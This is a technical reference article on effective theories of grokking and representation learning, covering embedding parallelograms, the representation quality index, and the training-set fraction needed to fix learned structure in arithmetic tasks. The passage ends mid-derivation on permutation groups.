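# Effective theories of representation learning: how learned representations and training set size determine generalisation

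## A network as a representation and a head

An effective theory of representation learning is a simplified mathematical model of how a neural network comes to generalise, that is, to answer correctly on examples outside its training set. The model divides the network into two parts. The first part turns each input into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the network's representation of the input. The second part, the head, turns that vector into an answer. Training changes both parts at once. Theorists make a few assumptions about how each part changes, and use them to try to predict whether the network will generalise, how long that will take, and how both depend on the number of training examples.

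Most of these theories deal with small arithmetic tasks. This restricts them severely, but it lets a researcher list every possible example, set the exact share the network will see, and work out in advance what a well-organised representation would look like, none of which is possible with photographs or English prose.

### The addition table

The simplest case is the one that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, set up at MIT. Their network learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1. It does not receive the numbers as digits or quantities. It receives them as bare symbols, and each symbol a has an embedding E_a, a vector of trainable numbers that starts out random. To answer a + b, the network looks up the two embeddings, adds them, and passes the sum to the head, a small multilayer perceptron (a stack of layers that each take weighted sums of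 their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function). The prediction is therefore

Dec(E_a + E_b),

where Dec stands for "decoder", another name for the head; some researchers also say "readout". In this model the embeddings are the whole representation.

Each possible answer c has its own target vector, which the head should produce. In the classification version of the task, this vector has a 1 in the position for c and zeros elsewhere. In the regression version, it is a fixed random vector. In both versions, the target for 14 is not systematically closer to the target for 15 than to the target for 3, so the targets contain no information about the order of the numbers. That order can be inferred only from which pairs share an answer.

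Since a + b and b + a count as the same example, the full table has p(p + 1)/2 entries. For p = 10, there are 55 entries (45 pairs of different numbers and 10 doubles), with answers from 0 to 18. The training data fraction is the number of training examples divided by this total, so 22 training pairs give a fraction of 0.4 and 45 give about 0.82. The experimenter measures generalisation on the remaining pairs, which form the validation set.

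The architecture adds embedding vectors rather than the numbers themselves, so building in addition does not give the network the answer. At the start of training, E_5 + E_9 has nothing to do with E_6 + E_8. If training moves the embeddings until these two sums coincide (the four embeddings then form a parallelogram), a head that has learned the answer to 6 + 8 will also give 14 for 5 + 9, even if that pair was not in the training set.

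The architecture is built to ignore the order of its two inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that this loses little generality. They cite a theorem that any function of two inputs that ignores their order can be written as ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂)), where φ acts as the embedding and ρ as the head. For example, one can multiply positive numbers by adding their logarithms and exponentiating the result. Addition that wraps round at a fixed number also fits this form, and such additions can be combined to form every finite commutative group. The theorem guarantees that a suitable embedding and head exist, but training may not find them. A network without the built-in sum also has to learn how to combine its inputs.

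Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the predictions on the training set are from their targets, and each step shifts every weight (adjustable number) in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The updated weights are w₁ = w₀ − η∇F(w₀), where w₀ holds the current weights, F is the loss, ∇F is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Weight decay also pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which favours solutions with small weights. The embeddings are weights too, and they are trained at the same time as the head. However, the two can be given different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, as Liu and colleagues did.

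### Grokking and the amount of data

The addition table is a simplified version of an experiment by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to fill in the tables of various operations on two symbols. One was division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round at 97. With half of the table as training data, the network answered nearly all the training examples correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Power and colleagues called it grokking when a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples.

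They chose that run because it was dramatic. It used no weight decay and was allowed ten times their usual number of steps. Long delays were still typical of all their operations when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed any generalisation. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together.

The most important observation for the theories is about training time. For the group S₅, whose 120 elements are the ways of rearranging five objects, Power and colleagues recorded the median number of steps to 99% validation accuracy at different training data fractions. Around fractions of 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the data lengthened this time by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over five percentage points. Final accuracy stayed at 100% throughout this range, so having less data delayed generalisation but did not prevent it.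 Fitting the training set took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps at every fraction, and if anything became faster as the set shrank, so a general slowing of training cannot explain the delay.

How much data a network needs also depends on the operation and the training method. On S₅, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions they tried. Operations that ignore the order of their inputs tended to need less data than closely related operations where order matters. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

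Later work has mostly confirmed the steep rise. Liu and colleagues found it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, after inducing grokking by cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) reports that grokking time falls exponentially as the training sample grows, although it found no explicit dependence on sample size in experiments with one of the training algorithms.

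More data does not always speed up generalisation, though. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to produce the table of scores that the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm computes when it aligns two strings of DNA letters. The networks needed the fewest steps to reach high validation accuracy when the training set was of intermediate size, and larger sets slowed them down. On three-digit multiplication, the same kind of network sped up with more data and then levelled off. The steep rise that Power and colleagues saw thus applies to small training sets, near the size at which generalisation first becomes possible. The simplified theories also make their main predictions in this range.

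### Three questions

These results led Liu and colleagues to ask why a network generalises on such tasks at all, why the training time needed to do so diverges as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions generalisation comes late.

A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can fit the training half of a table and fill in the other half with anything, without raising the training loss. Something other than the training loss must therefore favour the right completion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the representation, because once the embeddings have the structure of the task, the head has little freedom to get the unseen pairs wrong.

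Liu and colleagues' question about a critical size goes beyond what Power and colleagues measured. An exponential curve for training time is finite at every fraction, so a network that fails within 100,000 steps might succeed with more. A critical fraction is one below which even unlimited training would usually fail. Training curves alone can hardly establish that such a fraction exists, so Liu and colleagues argue from what the training examples imply, asking how much data it takes to determine the structure of the embeddings.

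They argue that the delay depends on how fast and how capable the head is relative to the representation. They trained networks over a grid of learning rates and weight decays and sorted the outcomes into four phases, one of which is grokking. Proper tuning could remove the delay. If so, grokking results from badly chosen settings, and the dependence on data is more basic than the delay.

### What an effective theory leaves out

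An "effective theory", a term from physics, is a description that keeps a few variables, replaces all other detail with assumptions or fitted constants, and holds only within known limits. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) gives the example of thermodynamics. Engineers could use its laws to improve steam engines long before anyone had derived those laws from the motion of molecules.

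In the addition task the variables that Liu and colleagues keep are the embeddings. In a real network the embeddings move because the head passes error signals back to them, and these signals depend on every weight in the head. The effective theory replaces all this with a direct attraction: whenever two training pairs have the same answer, the sums of their embeddings pull towards each other. An effective loss, which depends on the embeddings alone, expresses the pull, and the head drops out of the equations. (Roberts and Yaida, who worked with Boris Hanin, build a different kind of effective theory, which starts from the equations of a deep network with infinitely wide layers and adds corrections in powers of one over the width, whereas Liu and colleagues write down a rule for the embeddings in one small task and check it against training runs.)

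The simplification assumes an idealised head that fits every training example and never gives the same output for two different vectors. With such a head, two training pairs that share an answer must also share a sum. Real heads often fall short of this ideal. In modular addition with two-dimensional embeddings, Liu and colleagues saw a head that divided the plane into slices, like a pizza, and gave one answer throughout each slice. Two sums then only need to fall in the same slice to get the same answer, so a theory that measures the ordinary distance between them will miss structure that the head can use. A related difficulty is that embeddings with many dimensions may be perfectly ordered along one dimension and random along the rest. A head that has learned to ignore the random dimensions will generalise even though the representation looks disordered as a whole.

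The effective theory also leaves out the head's learning. Liu and colleagues motivate their effective loss with a calculation for a linear head in the limit where its learning rate goes to zero, so the head stays fixed while the embeddings change. A theory with a fixed head can address how much data the structure requires and how long the structure takes to form. It cannot describe a head that memorises the training set before the embeddings have moved, as happens in grokking, so Liu and colleagues studied that case experimentally. Even where the theory applies, it agrees with trained networks only qualitatively. The networks' embeddings follow paths similar to the predicted ones but do not match them exactly, and Liu and colleagues suggest the missing head as a possible reason.

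### Lazy and rich training

How far a representation moves at all during training varies from one network to another. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, described an extreme in which it hardly moves. They called training lazy when the network behaves from start to finish like its linear approximation around the initial weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

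Here f(w, x) is the output for input x, and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The gradient at w₀ acts as a fixed list of features of the input, and training only changes how much weight each feature gets. In effect, the network fits a linear head to a random representation. In the rich regime, the features themselves change to suit the task. Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the scale of the initial weights controls the transition, and that large initial weights make a network lazier. They use "kernel" for lazy and "active" for rich.

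*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial, places networks on a continuous scale of richness, with no sharp border between the two regimes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that "rich" covers many different ways of learning features. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images lost accuracy when trained in the lazy regime. The effective theory of the addition table would have nothing to describe in a fully lazy network, because the embeddings would barely move during training.

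The regime also affects how much data a network needs. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) studies networks learning a quadratic function of D input variables. A lazy network needs a number of examples that grows as D², while a network that learns features needs only a number that grows as D. Between these two amounts, a network can generalise only if its features change. A network that starts out lazy in this range first fits its training set with its initial features and generalises later, once better features have formed. Kumar and colleagues proposed that this transition from lazy to rich training explains grokking, and they could lengthen or remove the delay by rescaling the network's output. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes grokking in the same terms, with the features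 reorganising in a second, much slower phase.

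## Predicting accuracy from the structure of the embeddings

A network outside the lazy regime moves its embeddings during training, but this helps with unseen pairs only if the embeddings end up in an arrangement that suits the task. Liu and colleagues measure how suitable the arrangement is by counting the parallelograms the embeddings form. They also use these parallelograms to predict how much of the addition table a trained network will answer correctly.

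### Parallelograms

Four symbols i, j, m and n form a parallelogram when

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

Rearranging this equation gives E_i − E_m = E_n − E_j. The step from m to i has the same length and direction as the step from j to n, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with i opposite j. A symbol may appear twice, as in E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, which places the embedding of 1 halfway between those of 0 and 2. If the embeddings have only one dimension, the points all lie on a line, but the equation stays the same. Trained weights never satisfy it exactly, so Liu and colleagues treat the two sums as equal if they are within a small distance δ of each other, which they set at 0.01 in one set of experiments.

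In a network that has fitted its training set perfectly, a parallelogram can only join pairs with equal sums. To prove this, suppose that E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n although i + j and m + n are different numbers. Write Y_c for the target vector of answer c. Zero training loss means that Dec(E_i + E_j) = Y_{i+j} and Dec(E_m + E_n) = Y_{m+n}. The head receives the same vector in both cases and must give the same output, so Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n}. But different answers have different targets. In the classification task this is true by construction, and in the regression task two random vectors coincide with probability zero. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction. (In classification the loss only approaches zero, but the argument still works, because one output cannot be the right answer to two different sums.)

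Liu and colleagues state this result for any parallelogram, but their proof works only if both pairs are in the training set. If 5 + 9 is not in the training set, E_5 + E_9 could equal E_6 + E_7, and the network would then output 13. The result also does not establish that the correct parallelograms form, since a head can learn to output 14 for two vectors that are far apart.

### The representation quality index

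The representation quality index, or RQI, is the share of all correct parallelograms that the learned embeddings contain:

RQI = (parallelograms present in the embeddings) / (parallelograms the task permits).

A parallelogram is possible whenever two different pairs in the full table have the same sum. For p = 4 there are three: E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, and E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2. For p = 10 there are 70.

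Evenly spaced embeddings, which Liu and colleagues call a linear representation, have an RQI of 1. They take the form E_k = a + kb, where a and b are fixed vectors, so E_i + E_j = 2a + (i + j)b, which depends only on i + j. Random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

RQI values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret because the parallelograms depend on one another. When p = 4, any two of the three equations imply the third, so if the equations must hold exactly, the RQI can only be 0, one third or 1. An RQI of one half in a larger table does not mean that the network has learned half of what it needs.

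Liu and colleagues illustrate the index with two networks that add numbers from 0 to 10 using two-dimensional embeddings. Both answered every training example correctly. The one with an RQI of 0 got about 10% of the validation examples right, and the one with an RQI of 0.6 got about 90%. Two runs prove little, but they show that a network can do well on unseen pairs with an RQI well below 1.

### From parallelograms to predicted accuracy

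This is possible because an unseen pair needs only one suitable parallelogram. In the earlier example, where the network has fitted 6 + 8 but never seen 5 + 9, the parallelogram E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8 is enough, because then

Dec(E_5 + E_9) = Dec(E_6 + E_8) = Y_14.

It makes no difference whether 7 + 7, the third pair with this sum when p = 10, coincides with them.

To predict accuracy, Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole table. They take the training set D and add every pair (i, j) for which some training pair (m, n) has the same sum and E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n in the trained embeddings. The predicted accuracy is the size of this augmented training set divided by the size of the full table. Since the full table includes the training examples, a network that has memorised 40% of the table without generalising to the rest has a predicted accuracy of 40%.

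They tested this on the table for p = 10, with one-dimensional embeddings. They trained networks from many random seeds at different training data fractions, computed the predicted accuracy from each network's final embeddings, and compared it with the measured accuracy on the full table. They report that the two agreed well.

If the network gets every training example right and the sums coincide exactly, it must also get the added pairs right, so its accuracy cannot be lower than predicted. In the experiment, accuracy was not much higher than predicted either. The networks could in principle have found another way to answer unseen pairs, but apparently they seldom did. This agreement supports the claim that generalisation in this setting comes from the arrangement of the embeddings. It does not show that accuracy can be predicted before training, because the calculation uses the embeddings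 that training produces. Using the training set instead of the embeddings would not work either, because trained networks usually form fewer parallelograms than their training examples imply.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) defines a similar set from the training data alone. In its main task, each input has three symbols. A random function turns the first two into a hidden intermediate value, and a second random function combines that value with the third symbol to give the answer. Two different opening pairs count as equivalent if, in the training data, they give the same answer with at least k shared third symbols and never give different answers with the same third symbol. The training set's "coverage" is every input that can be reached from a training example by swapping equivalent parts.

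They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on this task with 50 symbols. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long they trained it. Inside the coverage, accuracy depended strongly on k. With 5,000 training examples, every test input built from familiar parts was already within coverage at k = 1, but one shared context was not enough in practice. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network reached high accuracy much sooner on test inputs with more supporting contexts. Where it succeeded, its internal vectors for equivalent pairs also formed tight clusters. Liu and colleagues' predicted accuracy does not address how much evidence a network needs, because it counts only coincidences already present in the embeddings.

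### Answers the training set never contains

A perfect representation does not guarantee perfect accuracy. When p = 10, the only pair that sums to 18 is 9 + 9. If that pair is missing from the training set, no parallelogram connects it to a training example, and the head is never trained to produce Y_18. In the regression task, Y_18 is a random vector that cannot be inferred from the other examples. In the classification task, every training example trains the head not to answer 18. A head that output the sum as an ordinary number could extrapolate to 18, but here the answers are arbitrary labels.

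The size of this effect depends on how many pairs share each answer. The following calculation is this reference's own. It assumes evenly spaced embeddings, a head that answers correctly whenever it has seen the answer in training and never otherwise, and a training set drawn at random from the 55 examples. If an answer has m pairs, the chance that a training set of n examples contains none of them is

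C(55 − m, n) / C(55, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For n = 22, an answer with one pair is missing with probability 33/55, or 60%. For an answer with two pairs, the probability is 33/55 × 32/54, or about 36%.

| Answers | Pairs per answer | Chance of being missing, 22 training examples (fraction 0.4) | Chance of being missing, 44 training examples (fraction 0.8) |
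|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 17, 18 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2, 3, 15, 16 | 2 | 36% | 3.7% |
| 4, 5, 13, 14 | 3 | 21% | 0.6% |
| 6, 7, 11, 12 | 4 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 7% | 0.01% |

Each missing answer costs the network all the pairs that share it. Multiplying each probability by the number of pairs in its row and adding the results gives the expected number of examples the network cannot answer. With 22 training examples, this is

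4 × 0.600 + 8 × 0.356 + 12 × 0.208 + 16 × 0.120 + 15 × 0.068 ≈ 10.7.

The expected accuracy on the full table is therefore about 81% at a training data fraction of 0.4. At 0.8, the network should get only about 1.2 examples wrong on average, for an expected accuracy of about 98%. All these errors fall on validation examples, so validation accuracy is lower, at about 68% for a fraction of 0.4 and 89% for 0.8.

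Liu and colleagues write that a linear representation would result in perfect generalisation. By their definition of predicted accuracy, this is true only if every answer occurs in the training set. In one of their illustrations, for p = 6, a few training examples together force the embeddings into even spacing, but the only answers in these examples are 2, 4 and 6. Only 8 of the 21 examples in the full table have one of these answers, so a network trained on those few examples alone would have a perfect representation but a predicted accuracy of 38%.

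In ordinary addition, reaching high accuracy can therefore take much more data than determining the representation. This gap is smaller in tasks where the answers are equally common, such as addition modulo an odd number p, where every answer has (p + 1)/2 pairs.

### Structure that the index misses

So far the embeddings have been simple enough that the distance between two sums is a good guide to whether the head will treat them alike. This is no longer true when the embeddings have many dimensions, because the head can ignore directions in which they are disordered. Liu and colleagues point out that the RQI can then be close to zero even in a network that generalises well.

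A little random variation is enough to cause this. Suppose that embeddings with 256 dimensions are spaced exactly one unit apart along the first dimension, and that each of the other 255 coordinates is random with a standard deviation of 0.1. For four different symbols with i + j = m + n, the first dimension adds nothing to the distance between E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n. Each of the others adds 4 × 0.1² on average to the squared distance, for a total of 10.2. The two sums are therefore about 3.2 units apart, more than three times the spacing between neighbouring answers along the first dimension. Every parallelogram fails the test, even though a head that uses only the first coordinate would receive perfectly evenly spaced values.

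Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to remove such disorder. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) notes that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does not reward shrinking irrelevant variation to zero. When its networks learned a task whose underlying structure was a two-dimensional lattice, standard training often left unexplained variation in additional dimensions. With the paper's proposed loss, two dimensions accounted for all the variation.

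Liu and colleagues found signs of the same thing in a transformer that learned addition modulo 53 with 256-dimensional embeddings. They computed the principal components of the final embeddings, the directions along which those embeddings vary most. The network could still reach 99% accuracy using only the first few components. Earlier in training, the network performed better with these final directions than with the directions that varied most at the time, so the head evidently does not always rely on the largest variation.

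Parallelograms can also be hidden in language models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked for them among features extracted from a language model. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen". The initial search found mostly noise, but the parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers projected out "distractor features", which are directions unrelated to the meaning of the words.

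Counting parallelograms only along the best direction would not repair the RQI, because with enough dimensions even random embeddings would score a perfect 1. Ten random embeddings in ten or more dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any list of ten numbers there is a direction w along which the embeddings take exactly those values. In particular, some w satisfies w · E_k = k for every k from 0 to 9. The same applies to 53 symbols in 256 dimensions. Liu and colleagues report that the initial embeddings of their transformer already showed much of the final structure when projected onto the final principal components. They take this as a sign that part of the structure existed before training, but with so many dimensions, some directions of this kind are bound to exist.

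Accuracy depends on whether the head finds a useful direction from its training examples. The embeddings alone cannot show this, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a better index would take the head into account. Later work, such as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), assesses the quality of the representation and the calibration of the head separately.

### Permutations of three objects

The prediction also becomes less exact when the order of the inputs matters. Liu and colleagues tested it on S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another gives a third, and since the order makes a difference, the table has 6 × 6 = 36 examples. Adding two embedding vectors would lose the order, so they gave each rearrangement a trainable 3 × 3 matrix instead. The network multiplies the two matrices and passes the product to the head:

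Dec(E_a E_b).

A generalised parallelogram is two pairs of embeddings with equal products, E_a E_b = E_c E_d, again within a small tolerance. The definitions of RQI and predicted accuracy do not change.

Here the measured accuracy was often higher than predicted. The prediction was only a lower bound, and Liu and colleagues conclude that some generalisation must come from a mechanism the RQI does not capture. Answers missing from the training set cannot explain the gap, since they would lower accuracy. They are also rare in this task, because each of the six answers has six examples and a random half of the table omits a given answer less than 1% of the time.

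Liu and colleagues do not identify the other mechanism. One possibility is that the head's output does not depend on all nine numbers in each product matrix. Two products could then lead to the same answer without being close to each other.

Alternatively, the head may use coarser regularities of the group. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) analysed networks with one fully connected layer that had learned the larger permutation groups S₅ and S₆. These networks split the group into cosets, equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside it, and used these blocks to perform the task perfectly. A network that combines information about several kinds of coset can identify the right answer without making the vectors of equivalent pairs coincide. However, the networks in that study did not have matrix multiplication built in, so it remains unknown whether the S₃ networks did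 anything similar.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, measure structure without relying on parallelograms. They study systems where vectors can be added and multiplied, such as complex numbers whose two parts wrap round at 7. The multiplication need not be commutative or associative. A table of coefficients, the structure tensor, determines the result of every multiplication and which sets of matrices multiply in the same way, which gives a standard for comparison with what the network has learned. They found that the network generalised at the same time as representations consistent with the algebra appeared in its layers. The link between structure and generalisation therefore extends well beyond addition, although the relevant structure differs from task to task.

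## How many examples fix the structure

Predicting accuracy before training requires using the training examples alone to determine which parallelograms will form. Liu and colleagues do this by imagining a network whose head forces the embeddings to form every parallelogram the training examples imply. Finding how many examples are needed to make even spacing the only possible arrangement then becomes a linear algebra problem.

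### The ideal model

Liu and colleagues call a network an ideal model if it fits every training example exactly and its head is injective, meaning the head never gives the same output for two different vectors.

Suppose the training set of such a model contains two pairs (i, j) and (m, n) with i + j = m + n. Because the model fits both examples,

Dec(E_i + E_j) = Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n} = Dec(E_m + E_n).

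An injective head gives equal outputs only for equal inputs, so E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, and the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

This is the converse of the earlier result that parallelograms between training pairs join only pairs with equal sums. The earlier result holds for any head, but this one requires an injective head, and real heads often aren't injective. The ideal model therefore shows how the training examples would constrain the embeddings if the head could not compensate for badly placed ones.

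### From training pairs to linear equations

Every two training pairs with the same sum now give one linear equation,

E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n = 0.

Each coordinate of a multi-dimensional embedding obeys the same equations separately, so it is enough to study embeddings with one coordinate. The unknowns are then p numbers, and the training set determines the equations they must satisfy. Liu and colleagues write n₀ for the dimension of the solution space, which is the number of independent ways the embeddings can vary while satisfying these equations.

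This dimension is at least two. Setting every E_k to 1 solves all the equations, because each side then equals 2. Setting E_k = k also solves them, because i + j = m + n. Any linear combination of these two solutions is also a solution, so shifting all the embeddings by the same amount or stretching them by the same factor preserves every parallelogram.

If n₀ is exactly two, no other solutions exist. Every solution then has the form E_k = a + kb, which is even spacing. If n₀ is three, there is another independent solution v_k, and the embeddings can take the form E_k = a + kb + v_k c for any c. One-dimensional embeddings can then be unevenly spaced, and embeddings with more dimensions can spread out over a plane. (The case b = c = 0, where all embeddings coincide, also solves the equations, but a network in that state gives the same output for every input and cannot fit two examples with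 different answers.)

The full table always reduces n₀ to two. For each k between 1 and p − 2, it contains the pairs (k − 1, k + 1) and (k, k), which share the sum 2k, so E_{k+1} − E_k = E_k − E_{k−1} and the embeddings are equally spaced. A training set also reduces n₀ to two if it supplies p − 2 independent equations, since each one removes one of the embeddings' p initial dimensions.

The same reasoning, which here is the reference's own argument, shows that modular addition has no ideal model once the data fix the structure. If the numbers wrap round at p, the full table makes all the gaps equal, including the gap from p − 1 back to 0. These p gaps sum to zero because they lead back to the starting point, so each gap must be zero and all the embeddings coincide. Networks that add two embeddings do learn modular addition, so their heads must give the same answer for many different vectors,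 as the head with the pizza slices does. The equations in this section therefore apply only to ordinary addition.

### Four symbols and six symbols

For p = 4, four of the ten examples are enough. The pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) share the sum 2, and the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) share the sum 4, so an ideal model must satisfy

E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1,
E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2.

The equation for sum 2 gives E_2 = 2E_1 − E_0. Putting this into the equation for sum 4 gives E_3 = 3E_1 − 2E_0. If b stands for E_1 − E_0, the four embeddings are E_0, E_0 + b, E_0 + 2b and E_0 + 3b, which are evenly spaced.

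Any two of the three equations for p = 4 imply the third, so E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2 holds even though the training set contains neither (0, 3) nor (1, 2). Liu and colleagues call such a parallelogram implicit because it follows from the other equations rather than directly from two training pairs.

They work through p = 6 by adding examples a few at a time. The pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) share the sum 4, and (1, 5) and (2, 4) share the sum 6. Rearranging the two equations gives

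E_3 − E_0 = E_4 − E_1 = E_5 − E_2,

so all steps of three symbols have the same length and direction. It follows that E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3. If (0, 5) is also in the training set, the network can answer 2 + 3 without having seen it. The pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) then place E_1 halfway between E_0 and E_2, and because the steps of three are equal, E_4 must lie halfway between E_3 and E_5. Finally, (3, 3) has the same sum as (2, 4) and places E_3 halfway between E_2 and E_4. The embeddings are now evenly spaced.

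Liu and colleagues count eight examples in this construction, but their list includes (2, 4) twice, so it uses only seven. Six are enough: the three pairs with sum 4, (0, 4), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the three with sum 6, (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). Shift and scale are free, so we can set E_2 = 0 and E_3 = 1. The embeddings in each pair with sum 4 must then add up to 0, and those in each pair with sum 6 must add up to 2. This gives E_1 = −1 and E_4 = 2, and then E_0 = −2 and E_5 = 3.

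These six examples fix the structure completely but do not help with any unseen pair, because they already include every pair with sum 4 or 6. The four examples for p = 4 also fix the structure without helping with any unseen pair. The structure helps only when the training set also contains some, but not all, of the pairs with another sum. For example, adding (0, 5) lets the network answer both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

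### The transition at 0.4

In an experiment the training set is a random sample, so it fixes the structure only with some probability. Liu and colleagues computed this probability for p = 10 at different training data fractions and found a transition around 0.4, or 22 of the 55 examples. Below this fraction, the equations almost always leave additional freedom.

They then trained networks on the same task and recorded how many steps each needed for its RQI to exceed 0.95, which requires at least 67 of the 70 possible parallelograms. These runs also showed a transition at 0.4. But each run had a limit of 10,000 steps, so some networks that failed might have succeeded with more time, particularly just above the threshold, where Liu and colleagues' theory predicts slow learning.

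Like Power and colleagues, Liu and colleagues saw generalisation become much harder below some amount of data. They say the transition agrees with Power and colleagues' findings, but this can be true only in that general sense. Power and colleagues' networks learned S₅ from a smaller share of its table, so 0.4 is not a universal threshold.

### A counting check

A simple count explains why the transition for p = 10 lies near 0.4. The calculations in this subsection are the reference's own.

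Suppose that n training examples have s different sums between them. If k of the examples share a sum, they give k − 1 equations, because once each pair equals the next, all the others follow. Adding up over the sums gives n − s equations. Some of these may follow from others, as the p = 4 example showed, so the number of independent equations is at most n − s. To fix the structure, a training set must therefore satisfy

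n − s ≥ p − 2.

For p = 10, the right-hand side is 8. The calculation above of a perfect representation's accuracy used the probability that a given answer is missing from a random training set. That probability also gives the average number of different sums in the set.

| Training examples | Training data fraction | Different sums seen, on average | Equations, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
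| 17 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 5.2 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| 33 | 0.60 | 16.4 | 16.6 |

At a fraction of 0.2, most examples yield no equation because no other example has the same sum. The average reaches the required 8 at almost exactly 22 examples, where Liu and colleagues place the transition.

Meeting the count is necessary but not sufficient, even when the training set is large. Removing the eight pairs from (0, 2) to (0, 9) from the full table for p = 10 leaves 47 examples, 85% of the table, which include all 19 sums and give 28 equations. But 0 now appears only in (0, 0) and (0, 1), and no other pairs have the same sums, so no equation contains E_0 and its position is free. By a rough estimate, a random training set of 22 examples leaves E_0 unconstrained slightly less than 10% of the time, and E_9 equally often. These cases, together with redundant equations,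 suggest that the probability of fixing the structure starts to rise steeply at a training fraction of 0.4, and that many training sets of this size still fail.

A well-chosen training set can have less than half of the 22 examples. For p ≥ 4, the pairs with a single sum never give p − 2 equations, so a successful set must contain at least two sums and therefore at least p examples. All the pairs with sums p − 2 and p − 1 make exactly p examples, and they fix the structure. They make E_k + E_{p−2−k} the same for every k, and likewise E_{p−2−k} + E_{k+1}, so the difference E_{k+1} − E_k is also the same for every k. For p = 10 this takes 10 examples, or 18% of the table. The fraction 0.4 thus describes random sampling.

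### Why larger tables need a smaller fraction

The required number of equations grows in proportion to p, while the table grows roughly as p²/2, so as p increases, a smaller fraction of the table is enough to guarantee passing the counting test. There are only 2p − 1 possible sums, so any training set with at least 3p − 3 examples passes. That is 27 of 55 examples (49%) for p = 10, but 297 of 5,050 (5.9%) for p = 100.

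Since passing the count does not guarantee success, this alone does not prove that the critical fraction falls. A direct argument about the gaps between neighbours does (again, this is the reference's own). If the training set contains both (k + 1, j) and (k, j + 1), which have the same sum, then

E_{k+1} − E_k = E_{j+1} − E_j,

so the gap after k equals the gap after j. At a training data fraction r, both pairs are present with a probability of about r². Even if they are not, the two gaps must be equal if some other gap is linked to both of them in this way. Each of the roughly p candidates for this role succeeds with a probability of about r⁴. As p grows, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially, while the number of gap pairs to check grows only as p². For any fixed r, however small, a large enough table will almost certainly have all its gaps equal.

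Small tables need a larger fraction of their examples for training. For p = 4, one can count every case exactly. The structure is fixed if the training set contains both pairs for at least two of the sums 2, 3 and 4. Only 3 of the 210 possible training sets with four examples meet this condition. The share rises to 43% with seven examples, 73% with eight and 100% with nine. The chance of success therefore reaches 50% at a training fraction between 0.7 and 0.8, far above the 0.4 for p = 10.

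Liu and colleagues tested the predicted threshold for addition only at p = 10, so their experiments do not show whether it changes with p as the equations require. The trend does appear in modular addition, where *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that for finite commutative groups, any fixed fraction of the table is enough once the group is large enough, provided training ends at a solution with the smallest possible weights.

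### The threshold for permutations

In networks trained on S₃, the group of six rearrangements of three objects, Liu and colleagues measured the transition at a training fraction of about 0.5, or 18 of the 36 examples. The parallelogram condition for S₃ equates two matrix products, so the equations are nonlinear and one cannot simply count the dimensions of their solution space.

New parallelograms are also harder to derive when order matters. In ordinary addition, two parallelograms that share a side imply a third. With matrices, suppose that

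E_a E_d = E_b E_c and E_f E_c = E_e E_d.

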